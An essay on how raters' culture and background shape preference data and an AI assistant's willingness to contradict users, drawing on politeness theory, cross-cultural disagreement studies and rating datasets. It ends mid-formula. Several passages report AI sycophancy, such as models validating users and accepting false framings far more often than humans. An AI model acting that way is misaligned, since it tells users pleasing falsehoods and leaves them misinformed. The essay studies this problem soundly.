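# How Raters' Culture and Background Shape What Counts as Polite Disagreement from an AI Assistant

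## How a rater's idea of good manners enters an assistant's training

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn their manners partly from people who compare answers. Companies pay or invite these people, known as raters or annotators, to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, then train the assistant on those choices. Some raters find it rude when an assistant tells a user that he is wrong, while others find it useful. If such differences follow culture and background, the choice of raters could affect how willing the trained assistant is to contradict users.

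Suppose a schoolteacher asks an assistant to tidy up a worksheet, and mentions that he tells his pupils every year that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The claim is false because the wall is far too narrow. A blunt correction begins "That is wrong. You cannot see the Great Wall from the Moon," and then tidies the worksheet. A gentle correction begins "Many of us learned this at school, and it is a lovely image, but the wall is too narrow to see from that far away," and offers a replacement sentence. An agreeing answer praises the claim as one that pupils will remember and polishes the wording. Both corrections contradict the teacher with the same fact and differ only in directness, meaning how openly they state the disagreement. The agreeing answer is as friendly as the gentle correction, but it is false.

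### From a click to a habit

When a rater sees two of these answers and clicks on one, the result is a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a mark on the preferred one. The company collects many of these pairs and uses them to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the marked answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. The assistant then writes answers to new prompts that no rater has read, and the reward model scores them in the raters' place. Further training makes the assistant more likely to write the kinds of answers that score high.

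This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, which makes little difference here. Others use a language model for part of the judging, guided by written principles. Human ideas of good manners enter that part only through whatever shaped the model and the principles.

The three answers form three possible pairs, and the results depend on which pair the rater sees. Suppose two raters both like the gentle correction best, but one prefers a rude truth to a polite falsehood, while the other would rather leave the claim about the wall uncorrected than see the teacher snubbed. Both choose the gentle correction whenever it is in the pair. If they see only the blunt correction and the agreeing answer, the first chooses the correction and the second chooses the agreeing answer. The company then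 records a preference for a false statement from a rater who would have chosen the true one if it had been offered in kinder words.

It is hard to predict what the reward model will learn from that mark, because the pair doesn't include the rater's reason. The blunt correction may have lost because of the words "That is wrong", or because it contradicted the teacher at all. If the data also contain plenty of gentle corrections that won, the model can learn to give harsh wording a low score. If they don't, it may learn to give any contradiction a low score, and the assistant then drifts towards letting errors stand. This argument is based on how the method works. Measurement is needed to show whether real preference data reward agreement, and what happens when raters of both kinds contribute to one pool.

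### Three judgements in one click

A rater who compares the blunt correction with the agreeing answer must judge at least whether each is right, whether each is polite, and which is better overall, but the rater's click records only the overall choice.

A rater's judgements of accuracy, politeness and overall preference can differ. One rater may know that the wall is invisible from the Moon and find the blunt correction impolite, but still prefer it because a worksheet for children ought to be correct. Another may agree with him on both points but prefer the answer that agrees with the teacher, because he gives politeness more weight relative to accuracy. A third may prefer the agreeing answer because he believes the wall is visible from the Moon. The second and third raters' clicks look identical, although only the second was protecting the teacher's feelings.

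When two groups of raters choose the agreeing answer at different rates, they may differ in what they know, in what they find rude, or in how they weigh accuracy against politeness. The difference in rates alone is therefore not enough to show that their manners differ. Written instructions can narrow the possibilities by specifying what raters should put first, but a rater who must choose between a rude answer and a false one still has to decide how much rudeness is acceptable.

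### Why a true sentence can offend

The usual explanation of the offence starts from the idea of face. In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1967) defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" by the line he appears to take in an encounter. A line is the pattern of words and gestures through which someone shows how he sees the situation and himself. The teacher's line is that he knows things and passes them on, and the correction brings in a fact that does not fit it.

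In Goffman's account, people normally guard one another's face as well as their own, and they accept each other's lines without necessarily believing them. In a footnote, he allows for open disagreement if each side shows respect by implying a view of the other person that the person would be willing to give of himself. The gentle correction meets this condition because it treats the teacher as someone who picked up a common error and would want to know. The agreeing answer leaves the teacher content but the pupils learn something untrue, which is closer to another practice Goffman describes in the same essay, replying carefully to save someone's face at the expense of his welfare.

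The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of polite wording on this idea. Their *Politeness* (1987) sets out to explain why speakers of quite different languages construct polite sentences in such similar ways. They divided face into positive face, the wish for other people's approval, and negative face, the wish to be left unhindered. A face-threatening act is anything said or done that puts either at risk. Their list of threats to the hearer's positive face, reproduced on eLanguages' teaching page *social interaction and face*, includes contradictions and disagreements.

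A speaker who has such an act in mind can choose among several ways of handling it. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, ranks them by how much they threaten the hearer:

- leave the thing unsaid;
- drop a hint ("You may want to check the line about the Moon");
- say it in words that respect the hearer's freedom to decide;
- say it in words that stress fellowship with the hearer;
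- say it baldly.

The blunt correction is the bald option. The gentle correction mostly stresses fellowship ("many of us learned this"). The agreeing answer omits the correction and also praises the error.

### The weight of a correction

How much care an act calls for depends, in this theory, on its weight. Kiyama and colleagues, in *Applicability of Brown and Levinson's Politeness Theory to a Non-Western Culture*, give the formula as

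W(x) = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R(x)

where W is the weight of the act x, D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the power of the hearer over the speaker, and R is how grave an imposition people in that culture hold the act to be. A heavier act calls for a more cautious strategy.

A trainee can stand in for the assistant. If she corrects her supervising teacher on her first day, distance and power are both high, so the correction carries a lot of weight. When an old friend on the staff corrects the same teacher, both are low, and the same words may pass as banter. In a society that treats contradiction as more serious, R is higher, and because the formula is a sum, the weight rises by the same amount for the trainee and the friend. The weight comes from the act of correcting the teacher, so a gentle correction weighs as much as a blunt one, but its wording offsets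 the weight. On this reading, a rater finds the blunt correction rude when he feels that the weight is considerable and sees nothing in the wording to offset it.

Some evidence suggests that the situation matters more than the people in it. Kiyama and colleagues gave 110 Japanese students a questionnaire with three imagined settings, such as a dispute over an expensive chair that a co-worker had let the rain ruin. The other person was older or younger, familiar or unfamiliar, and spoke either in his own favour or against himself. Each student chose whether to agree or disagree in 24 cases. The subject of the situation and the other person's attitude influenced these choices more strongly than his age, his familiarity or the student's gender. The questionnaire deliberately left out wording, so the result covers whether people disagree but not how bluntly they do it. The study was also limited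 to one country, so it cannot show that R differs between cultures.

The design also shows why counting contradictions in a dataset is a rough way to count offences. When someone criticizes himself, disagreeing with him saves his face and agreeing threatens it. If the teacher had written that he was hopeless at science, contradicting him would have been kind.

Not everyone accepts that speakers calculate politeness this way. Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews criticism, much of it from scholars of Japanese and Chinese, that polite speech follows largely from one's place in relation to others and less from a strategy for managing threats. She concludes that both operate everywhere, in differing proportions. That seems reasonable, and it makes the formula more useful for identifying what might matter than for predicting a rating.

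### When the speaker is a machine

The formula assumes two people, so most of its terms become uncertain when the speaker is an assistant, and it may not apply at all. One reason to think it does is a long-standing finding that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises under the name "Computers Are Social Actors": people tend to apply ordinary social rules to computers even when they know nobody is there. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) adds that people soften a contradiction even when they address it to a robot, which has no face to lose. However, the 40-person study behind that claim, *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots* (Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues, 2023), describes earlier findings on politeness towards robots as contradictory.

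These studies also examine how people answer machines rather than how machines answer people, as do the best figures on social distance and power. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) asked people to picture robots and humans in various roles, such as colleague or assistant, at home, at work and in public. Overall, respondents saw more distance between a person and a robot than between two people, and gave the person more power over the robot. *Analysis of indirectness in disconfirming answers towards humans and robots* infers that saying no to a robot should be a milder threat than saying no to a person.

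The inference reverses when the machine corrects the person. The hearer now has more power, and the distance is still large. Both terms increase the weight, so the formula implies that a correction from a machine should sting more than the same correction from a colleague. But this implication relies on answers to a questionnaire about robots, which may not apply to a chat window.

A deeper problem with the power term is that an AI has no fixed status relative to the user. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, describe exchanges with an AI as "role-fluid, status-undefined". A user may treat the system as an assistant, an expert, a collaborator or a confidant, and may switch between these roles within a conversation. The teacher will find the blunt correction insolent if he thinks of the AI as a clerk, but will read it as information he looked up if he thinks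 of it as an encyclopedia. A rater reading the exchange has to choose one of these roles for the AI, probably without noticing.

R is also unclear. In the theory, how grave an act is depends partly on whether the speaker has a right or a duty to perform it. A user who asks for a fact-check seems to grant that right, but the teacher asked only for a tidy worksheet. Even an explicit request may not settle the matter. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants who had asked for help still found it more threatening to their self-image when it came from an AI than when it came from a human colleague. Correction is not the same as help, but it seems unlikely to be easier to take.

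The rater is often not the user. A rater who reads the teacher's conversation has no face at stake in it and must imagine how the teacher would feel. Goffman thought that people dislike watching others lose face, so the rater may well rate the blunt correction lower on the teacher's behalf, based on the rater's own standard of what a teacher should have to tolerate.

People hold back from contradicting others partly because doing so risks their own standing. An assistant has no standing to protect, so any restraint it shows has to come from its training, including the choices raters make.

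### Sycophancy as too much face-saving

In AI research, sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them when the facts or the situation call for something else. Sycophantic people usually have a motive, such as getting a promotion. Du and colleagues point out that an AI system has no such aims, and trace its sycophancy to training data, training objectives and design choices that favour agreement. They also note that an answer can be factually accurate and still be sycophantic if it is oriented towards pleasing the user.

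Most sycophancy tests measure whether a model agrees when a user states a belief that can be shown to be false. The agreeing answer about the Great Wall would fail such a test. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, argue that these tests miss most of what happens when people ask for personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They define sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, and count agreement with a false belief as a special case. Their test, ELEPHANT, measures five behaviours: comforting users without criticism, telling them they are morally right, hedging, suggesting only steps that leave their situation unchanged, and accepting the assumptions in their questions.

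The test covered eight models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for human respondents. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for humans. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models on average cleared 42% of the posters whom the forum had found at fault. Under the new definition of sycophancy, Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked as the least sycophantic model, whereas an earlier test had ranked it as the most.

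Hedging is the hardest of the five behaviours to separate from good manners. The models used indirect language in 87% of answers and the humans in 20%, and ELEPHANT counts this towards sycophancy. But the gentle correction is also indirect, and it tells the teacher the truth. Cheng and colleagues do separate behaviours of wording from behaviours of substance, and they say they do not treat the human answers as the correct ones. Still, they use those answers as the baseline for how much face-saving is normal, and some of the ones printed in the paper are very blunt. One reply to a woman whose boyfriend had started vaping opens with "End it." People from a place where nobody talks like that to a stranger would have set a different baseline, and might have found the models' hedging unremarkable. They might still have objected to the agreeing answer, since someone who dislikes blunt speech can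 still want the worksheet to be right.

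## How cultures differ in what counts as a rude contradiction

Since at least the 1980s, linguists and psychologists have compared how people from different countries disagree, often with language learners or international companies in mind. They studied conversations between people and mostly asked what a speaker would say, not how it would come across to someone reading the exchange later. Their research is still the obvious place to look for differences that might arise when a company recruits raters from several countries.

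How the researchers collected their data affects how much it can show. Many used a discourse completion task, in which participants read about an imagined situation and write what they would say. The answers are easy to compare, but someone writing at a desk has time to be tactful and risks nothing by being blunt. Questionnaires ask people to describe their own habits, which they may misjudge. Recordings capture what people really say, but topics and relationships vary between conversations, so it is hard to attribute a difference to culture. *Request Strategies*, a book on requests in Mandarin and Korean, used both role plays and recorded conversations, and its findings raise doubts about how much the method shapes the data.

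### High-context and low-context cultures

The anthropologist Edward Hall drew the field's most familiar distinction, between high-context and low-context cultures. People in high-context cultures draw on many social cues, such as who is speaking to whom, and can leave much unsaid, while people in low-context cultures draw on few cues and state their message explicitly. Researchers usually count Korea, China and Japan as high-context and the United States as low-context. Many also expect people to hint more in collectivist cultures, which prioritize group harmony, because a hint disturbs that harmony less than an open objection.

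The distinction applies to listening as well as speaking. Suppose the assistant tells the teacher with the Great Wall worksheet, "You may want to check the line about the Moon." The hint is equally polite however he reads it, but it may not work as a correction. If he is used to reading between the lines, he will gather that the claim is false. If he takes words at face value, he may think the check is optional and print the worksheet unchanged.

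Thomas Holtgraves (1997) developed a questionnaire, the conversational indirectness scale, to measure how indirectly people communicate. According to *Choosing One's Words* (Berrios, Hu and Vaid, 2025), ten of its 19 statements measure how much people look for hidden meanings in others' remarks, and nine measure how much they leave unstated in their own. Holtgraves gave the scale to American undergraduates and a Korean translation to undergraduates in Seoul. The Koreans scored higher on both parts, and he attributed this to Korea's more collectivist culture.

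Berrios and colleagues gave the same scale to 56 native English-speaking and 32 native Korean-speaking students at a Texas university and found no overall difference between the groups. The English speakers looked for hidden meanings more than they produced them (4.63 against 3.53 on a seven-point scale), while the Korean speakers showed no reliable difference between the two. Berrios and colleagues point out that their Korean students had lived in the United States for 4.4 years on average and answered in English. With only 32 Korean speakers, they could also have missed a modest difference between the groups.

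An earlier study by Hara and Kim (2004) at the University of Hawaii also found no significant difference between Asian and European American students. Students who saw themselves as closely connected to other people did score as more indirect. So the gap appeared between students in Seoul and students in America, but not between groups living in the same place. A company that recruits "Korean raters" could get people who show this gap or people who don't, depending on where it recruits them.

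The scale is also weak evidence of how people react to contradiction. Someone can hint that they want a lift home and still think a false statement should be contradicted plainly. A high score describes how a person talks and listens in general, which doesn't establish that they would find "That is wrong" rude.

### Disagreeing with a superior

Brown and Levinson's formula rates a correction as more face-threatening when the hearer has power over the speaker, and some evidence suggests that rank matters more in Korea than in the United States. Holtgraves and Yang (1992), which compared how Koreans and Americans word requests, is usually cited for the claim that Koreans adjust their politeness more to the other person's status. *Politeness in power-asymmetrical e-mail requests of Korean and American corporate employees* reports a similar pattern: power mattered more than familiarity to the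 Korean employees, and this was less true of the Americans. Two groups of Korean employees with different amounts of intercultural experience also gave different reasons for how they wrote. These results apply only loosely to contradictions, which question what someone knows rather than ask for a favour.

Leslie Beebe and Tomoko Takahashi (1989) studied how Japanese learners of English disagree. *Discourse Markers in Cross-Cultural Conversation* (Jung, 2008) reports that they showed the other person's status affected how directly the learners disagreed. *"I'm not agree with you." ESL Learners' Expressions of Disagreement* (Kreutel, 2007) adds that the Japanese speakers often did not disagree at all, and sometimes asked a question instead, as is common in Japanese. A question such as "Can one really see that far?" would lead the teacher to notice his mistake without being told of it.

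Chinese students also seem to take more care with superiors. *A Contrastive Study on Disagreement Strategies for Politeness* (Liang and Han, 2005) gave American and Chinese college students a completion task with five scenarios. The Chinese students used more politeness strategies and more forms of address than the Americans when disagreeing with a superior. With peers, both groups used fewer politeness strategies as social distance grew, but the Chinese students disagreed more often and the Americans less often. The Chinese result would surprise an outsider who assumes that Chinese speakers avoid open disagreement, especially with people they barely know.

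Americans also disagree differently depending on rank, but they may be more confrontational with superiors than with subordinates. Hamdan, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreement Strategies in the Discourse of American Speakers of Arabic*, classed 168 responses to six scenarios as confrontational or non-confrontational. They classed 71% of responses to superiors as confrontational, compared with 46% to equals and 29% to subordinates.

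However, the scenarios differed in more than rank. In one, a superior accused the speaker of plagiarism, while in another, a subordinate gardener had an idea about planting potatoes. Most people would respond more sharply to the accusation. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants confronted a professor who had only taught something false just as often as the one who made the accusation. Participants were also working in a foreign language, which can make people sound blunter than they mean to.

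### Correcting a professor

Of these studies, *Disagreeing with Your Professor* (Cai, Ebsworth and Ebsworth, 2024) comes closest to putting participants in a rater's position, because they judged ready-made responses instead of composing their own. The participants were 46 Chinese and 46 American graduate students of language education at one American university. Each read about a professor who makes a mistake in a class discussion while most of the class seems to agree with him. They then rated four ways of handling the situation, on scales where 7 was the most favourable score. The table gives the average scores for how good, courteous and inoffensive each response seemed.

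| Response | Good: Chinese | Good: American | Courteous: Chinese | Courteous: American | Inoffensive: Chinese | Inoffensive: American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak to the professor after class | 5.63 | 5.26 | 6.11 | 5.80 | 3.83 | 5.28 |
| Disagree in class | 5.39 | 5.89 | 5.00 | 5.80 | 3.76 | 4.80 |
| Let the matter drop | 2.13 | 2.87 | 4.87 | 4.74 | 4.02 | 5.37 |
| Send a polite e-mail | 5.74 | 4.78 | 6.15 | 5.41 | 3.89 | 4.91 |

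The Americans liked open disagreement best, the Chinese students liked the e-mail best, and each group's favourite came third with the other. On courtesy, the Americans gave speaking up in class the same score as waiting until afterwards, while the Chinese students scored speaking up 1.1 points lower than waiting. This sort of difference matters for training because only the Chinese students gave disagreement a lower courtesy rating for being open.

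The offence scores are harder to interpret. The Chinese students rated all four responses, even silence, close to the neutral midpoint, and the Americans rated all four as less offensive than that. If the Chinese students had found open disagreement especially offensive, its score should stand out from the other three, but it hardly does. The gap between the groups may reflect how they use rating scales more than what they think of contradicting a professor.

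Both groups rated letting the matter drop far below everything else, and the Chinese students rated it lower than the Americans did. In follow-up interviews with ten people from each group, six of the Chinese students objected to staying silent. Some of them admitted that many Chinese students would still stay silent, and one said that for such students "saving face may be more important than finding the true answer."

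The interviews also show that people can share a preference for different reasons. Eight of the ten Chinese students preferred less direct options. Four said students might not want the professor to lose face, but five lacked confidence that they were right, and three worried about handling a delicate moment in English. Seven of the ten Americans said that professors value dissenting opinions. Two people in each group went against the trend, and one American said she would probably hold back, out of respect, in a class of mostly international students.

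None of the four responses was blunt. The student who disagrees in class begins with "I can appreciate what you are saying", so the study compares when and in front of whom people disagree, not how harshly. Three of the responses also mentioned a feeling: discomfort for waiting until after class, confidence for speaking up and anxiety for dropping the matter. The e-mail response mentioned none, which may have affected the ratings. The Chinese participants had an American classroom in mind, and Cai and colleagues warn that these participants might answer differently about a Chinese one.

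A correction from an assistant is normally private, like an e-mail. If the Chinese students found open disagreement less courteous because it had an audience, they may object less to an assistant correcting them than to a student correcting a professor in front of a class.

### At work and outside it

*Conversing Across Cultures* (Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues, 2003) argued that the gap between Americans and East Asians depends on the setting. In its account, American Calvinists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries believed that people should keep personal feeling out of their work, and a secular form of that belief survives in American workplaces. The paper therefore predicted that Americans would pay less attention to hints and feelings at work than elsewhere, while people from cultures without this tradition would not change in the same way.

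Three of the four studies by Sanchez-Burks and colleagues used Holtgraves's scale, with its statements reworded to be about one particular person. Some participants thought of someone they dealt with only at work, and others of someone they met only outside it. Among 35 American, 58 Korean and 59 Chinese business students, the Americans were less indirect at work than either other group, but the groups did not differ outside work. The Koreans were more indirect at work than outside it, which the researchers had not expected.

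The pattern appeared again among undergraduates at an American university, 82 of them European Americans and 137 from East Asia. The European Americans averaged 2.94 on indirectness with a work contact and 3.72 with someone outside work, while the East Asians averaged 3.74 and 3.61. When Sanchez-Burks and colleagues controlled for each student's collectivism, the overall gap between the groups was no longer reliable, but the European Americans were still more direct with work contacts than with people outside work.

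In another study by the same researchers, 151 employees of two American-owned corporations in Thailand, all fluent in Thai and English, completed the questionnaire in a randomly chosen language. Those who answered in English reported being less indirect at work than outside it, as the Americans had. Those who answered in Thai reported being equally indirect in both settings. The return rate was higher for the Thai version (83%) than for the English one (54%), so the two groups may have differed in more than language. Even so, the result suggests that the language of a rating form could change the standards of politeness a bilingual rater applies.

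Their remaining study tested understanding and found much less difference between cultures. In it, 55 American, 59 Chinese and 47 Korean business students read a note that tactfully summarised a very poor evaluation and ended with "Good job!", then guessed the marks behind it. The true average was 3.14 out of 9, but every group guessed about 6. The Americans did somewhat worse when they believed the note came from a workplace (6.24) than when they believed it came from a friend (5.86), but the cultures did not differ reliably in either setting. An American wrote the original note, which may have given the American readers an advantage.

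If praise and hedging misled business students in all three countries, a gentle correction that uses them could mislead the teacher too. He might read "it is a lovely image" and conclude that his claim about the wall is mostly right. A rater who knows the fact will not notice the problem, because he already knows what the correction means.

It is unclear whether a chat with an assistant resembles a work setting. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the task or the presence of colleagues makes Americans adopt their work manners. If it is the task, American raters should accept plain speaking about a worksheet or a spreadsheet but want more tact when the user asks about a quarrel with his brother. They would differ from Korean raters mainly on office tasks and hardly at all on personal advice. If it is the presence of colleagues, how much tact American raters want would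 depend on whether they think of an assistant as a colleague.

Rating is also paid work for many raters, so an American who judges answers all day may apply office manners to every conversation he reads, including those about marriages and funerals. This is a guess, but if it is right, American raters would underestimate how much tact American users want in conversations about their private lives.

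### Blunt strangers and friendly arguments

Several findings contradict the idea that the West is direct and the East indirect. For example, *Turn-Taking and Disagreement* compares recorded, spontaneous conversations in American English and Mandarin Chinese. The two groups differed in their use of strong disagreement and long stretches of overlapping talk. The Chinese speakers did not react negatively to either, and said in interviews afterwards that they found both acceptable. This is compatible with the caution that Chinese students showed towards a professor, since not having to defer to anyone can make a conversation lively.

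East Asian groups that a Western company might treat as one also differ from each other. Chen and Wang (2021), in *First order and second order indirectness in Korean and Chinese*, gave 45 Korean and 44 Chinese undergraduates a completion task that asked for opinions on matters such as a boring conference or a tiring workload. Closeness had nearly opposite effects on the two groups. The Koreans gave 42 indirect opinions at first meetings and 71 with acquaintances, while the Chinese gave 30 and 19. From acquaintances to friends, the number dropped slightly among the Koreans and rose by 30 among the Chinese.

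Chen and Wang's discussions with five Korean and seven Chinese participants help explain the pattern. The Koreans considered it rash or shallow to be direct with someone they had just met, and selfish to be too blunt with an acquaintance. The Chinese participants saw directness with a stranger as a sign that a person is not scheming. With an acquaintance, they considered directness sincere and too much indirectness slick. If they judge an assistant as they would an acquaintance, they might trust the gentle correction of the worksheet less than the blunt one.

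Both groups also worried about who else might hear. When they imagined telling a hotel roommate that a conference was boring, they wondered whether the roommate knew the organisers and might report them, though nothing in the scenario suggested this. This caution protects the speaker, so it is much better evidence of the risks people see in being frank than of whether frankness from others would hurt them.

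Chen and Wang found no significant effect of status on the choice between direct and indirect opinions in either group, which seems to conflict with the studies of superiors. This may be partly because Koreans also express respect through honorifics, which are verb endings, nouns and forms of address that speakers choose according to their relationship with the listener. *The role of linguistic indirectness and honorifics in achieving linguistic politeness*, a study of requests by 50 Korean speakers, describes how they combine honorifics with different levels of directness to be polite. In Chen and Wang's discussions, the Koreans judged statements full of honorifics to be less straightforward, whatever the statements said.

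A correction in Korean can therefore be both plain and respectful, but an English translation would convey only the plainness. Chen and Wang also cite Yu (2011), which found no significant correlation between how indirect Korean speakers judged a request to be and how polite they judged it to be. Research on English, Hebrew and Polish likewise found no simple relationship between indirectness and politeness. These findings undermine the assumption that anyone who values politeness will prefer hints.

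*Disagreement Speech Acts*, a thesis, used a video task, a completion task and a role play to test how 32 Japanese learners of English in New Zealand recognised and expressed disagreement. The learners could be quite direct when they disagreed with a native speaker they did not know well, but they often used elaborate politeness strategies as well. They tended to be less direct with someone they knew.

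Some bluntness comes from speaking a foreign language. Kreutel gave ten written scenarios to 27 learners of English from ten countries, most of them Asian, and to 27 American native speakers. She counted features that soften a disagreement, such as hedges and explanations, and features that make it harsher, such as a bare "no". Softening features made up 65% of the learners' total and 84% of the native speakers'. The learners also gave up on disagreeing in 19.9% of responses, compared with 11.9% for the native speakers. Learners can therefore seem both too blunt and too timid because they lack phrases for softening a disagreement.

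In one of Jung's recorded conversations, an American suggests to a Korean friend, a researcher, that he could find a job at a pharmaceutical company. The Korean answers "But" and gives reasons why a university would be better. In the same situation, the Americans in Jung's recordings tended to start with "well", which warns the listener that disagreement is coming. The Korean learners never did. Someone who judged Korean manners by this conversation would conclude that Koreans are more direct than Americans.

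Americans are less direct than their reputation. Kreutel reviews research in which native speakers of English hesitate before disagreeing, give reasons, and rarely say "I disagree" in friendly conversation. *The Perceived Value of Direct and Indirect Influence Strategies* (1993) reports that American, Japanese and Korean students all named direct strategies as their first choice for getting their way and indirect ones as a last resort. The Japanese and Korean students had a less confrontational style, but the three groups were more alike than different.

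In some communities, contradicting someone is friendly. Tamar Katriel (1986) wrote about *dugri*, or straight talk, among native-born Israeli Jews. Chen and Wang cite her among researchers who link directness in Hebrew with closeness and honesty. Deborah Schiffrin (1984) described Jewish speakers in Philadelphia for whom arguing was a way of being sociable. Chen and Wang also cite research that connects directness with warmth in Polish and with group membership in Igbo, a language of Nigeria. To someone with these habits, a soft correction can seem cold, because it implies that they are too distant or too fragile to argue with.

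Open disagreement from an assistant may not seem friendly in this way. Friends can argue openly because they know the friendship will survive, but the teacher has no friendship with the assistant. An Israeli rater might welcome "That is wrong" from an assistant as honest, or might feel that the assistant has not earned the right to talk to him that way. Research on human conversation cannot show which reaction is more likely.

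### From speakers to raters

Unlike nearly everyone in these studies, a rater judges a contradiction without having to say it or being the person who hears it. The Chinese and American students who judged ways of correcting a professor come closest to this position, but they read about the incident in the first person, as the student facing the dilemma.

Some cultural differences should shrink when people judge disagreement instead of voicing it. Much of the indirectness in the interviews came from people's fears for themselves, such as being mistaken, struggling with English or having their words reported. A rater who reads an assistant's correction runs none of these risks, so he may dread correcting a superior and still prefer an assistant that corrects the teacher. The Chinese students rated silence lowest, although some thought that many Chinese students would stay silent in practice.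 This suggests that ratings, which record what people approve of, can favor more outspoken behavior than the raters' own.

Other differences may persist or even grow. Uh's doctoral thesis on conversations between British and Korean speakers found that people can mean different things by "polite". When British participants rated other British participants, politeness scores correlated with how likeable and relaxed the person seemed. When Koreans rated other Koreans, the scores correlated with formality and interest. If a rating form asks how polite an answer is, British raters may reward the warmth of "Many of us learned this at school", while Korean raters may look for a more formal tone.

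Raters must also decide whose standards of politeness to apply. A Korean who judges English answers for an American company may apply the manners he would expect at home or the ones he thinks Americans expect. The results for the bilingual Thai employees and the Korean students in Texas suggest that language and place of residence can bring people closer to American habits. Asking raters where they live and which language they are working in might capture some of this influence, which nationality alone would miss.

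These studies therefore suggest only that raters from different cultures are likely to disagree more about how openly an assistant should correct someone than about whether it should. Among the 92 students who judged ways of correcting a professor, both groups rated every form of speaking up well above silence, and differed mainly over which form was best. If raters are like those students, most should prefer the gentle correction of the worksheet to the answer that praises the error, whatever their background. Whether they would also prefer the blunt correction to that praise is harder to predict, because no one in these studies had to choose between a rude answer that was true and a pleasant one that was false.

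## How different groups rate the politeness of the same text

Politeness ratings give more direct evidence about raters than studies of conversation do. Computer scientists have collected several large sets of these ratings, mostly to train software that recognises polite language. Some sets also include information about who the raters were, so researchers can compare groups.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes its raters in the most detail. For its dataset, POPQUORN, 506 people in the United States gave 25,042 politeness ratings to 3,718 work e-mails. Pei and Jurgens hired the raters through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked for a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race.

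The e-mails consisted of 1,372 originals from managers at Enron, the American energy company, and 2,346 rewrites by another 257 people, whom Pei and Jurgens had asked to make the originals sound more polite. Each rater read about 50 e-mails in random order, imagined that a colleague had sent them, and scored each one from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite).

The raters agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Pei and Jurgens used a regression to test whether the raters' backgrounds explained some of the disagreement. The regression estimates how much a rating shifts with each trait of the rater, holding the e-mail and the rater's other traits constant.

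| Raters | Compared with | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.042 |
| Non-binary | Men | −0.048 (not significant) |
| Black | Asian | +0.192 |
| White | Asian | +0.060 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | +0.057 (not significant) |
| College degree | High school | −0.145 |
| Graduate degree | High school | −0.135 |
| Aged 25–29 | Aged 18–25 | +0.291 |
| Aged 30–34 | Aged 18–25 | +0.078 |
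| Aged 35–39 | Aged 18–25 | +0.169 |
| Aged 40–44 | Aged 18–25 | +0.137 |
| Aged 45–49 | Aged 18–25 | +0.296 |
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | +0.305 |
| Aged 54–59 | Aged 18–25 | +0.198 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.249 |
| Over 65 | Aged 18–25 | +0.209 |

Every older group rated the e-mails as more polite than the youngest raters did, and people with degrees rated them as less polite than people without degrees did. Pei and Jurgens suspect that status explains the education gap, since people with more education usually have more social standing. That would fit Brown and Levinson's formula, in which a potentially offensive act is more serious when the hearer has more power. But the raters reported their education and not their status, so this explanation is a guess.

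### Adding up the differences

The effects look small one at a time, but they can add up. Take a Black man aged 50 to 54 who has a high-school education. The regression adds 0.192 to his rating for race and 0.305 for age, and nothing for gender or education, because men and people with a high-school education are the reference groups. For an Asian woman aged 18 to 25 with a graduate degree, it subtracts 0.042 for gender and 0.135 for education. It therefore predicts that he will rate the same e-mail higher than she does by

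0.192 + 0.305 + 0.042 + 0.135 = 0.674

or about 0.67 points. For a typical e-mail in the set, the predicted ratings are 3.66 and 2.99.

The effect of rewriting shows how large this gap is. Making the e-mails more polite raised their average score by 0.8 points, from 2.8 to 3.6. The new versions had 26% more words and 36% more sentences, with more thanks, greetings and positive language. If the man scored an original e-mail and the woman scored its politer version, their marks might be almost equal.

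However, the regression's predicted ratings for these two people are near opposite ends of its range, and most groups differ far less. The gap between raters with a college degree and raters with a high-school education is less than a fifth of the effect of rewriting.

The sum also assumes that each trait has the same effect regardless of a rater's other traits, so that being 52 shifts a Black man's ratings as much as an Asian woman's, and a degree affects young and old raters equally. The regression has no terms for combinations of traits, so it cannot test this assumption. Probably only one or two of the 506 people in the sample, if any, fit either description. Pei and Jurgens also did not test whether some groups lower their ratings more than others do when an e-mail is blunt, a difference that could change which of two answers a group prefers.

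A program that estimates how certain a text sounds scored the politer versions 3% lower than the originals, a side effect that matters more for corrections than for office e-mails. The drop is small, but it reflects a common idea that politeness involves sounding less sure. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of software that rewrites text in a different style, illustrates politeness by changing "You are wrong" to the kinder but less certain "I think you might be mistaken".

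The gentle correction of the schoolteacher's worksheet avoids this problem because it is warm towards the teacher and firm that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon. But a rater who scores only politeness has no reason to rank it above a correction that suggests the wall might be visible after all.

### How far to trust the differences

The regression accounts for differences in politeness between e-mails but not for differences in generosity between raters. Each person gave about 50 ratings, so if one 52-year-old man is generous, the regression treats each of his high scores as separate evidence about people in their early fifties. Its p-values, which show how easily chance could produce each difference, are therefore probably too small.

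A standard formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. Repeated ratings from the same people inflate the uncertainty of a group difference by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

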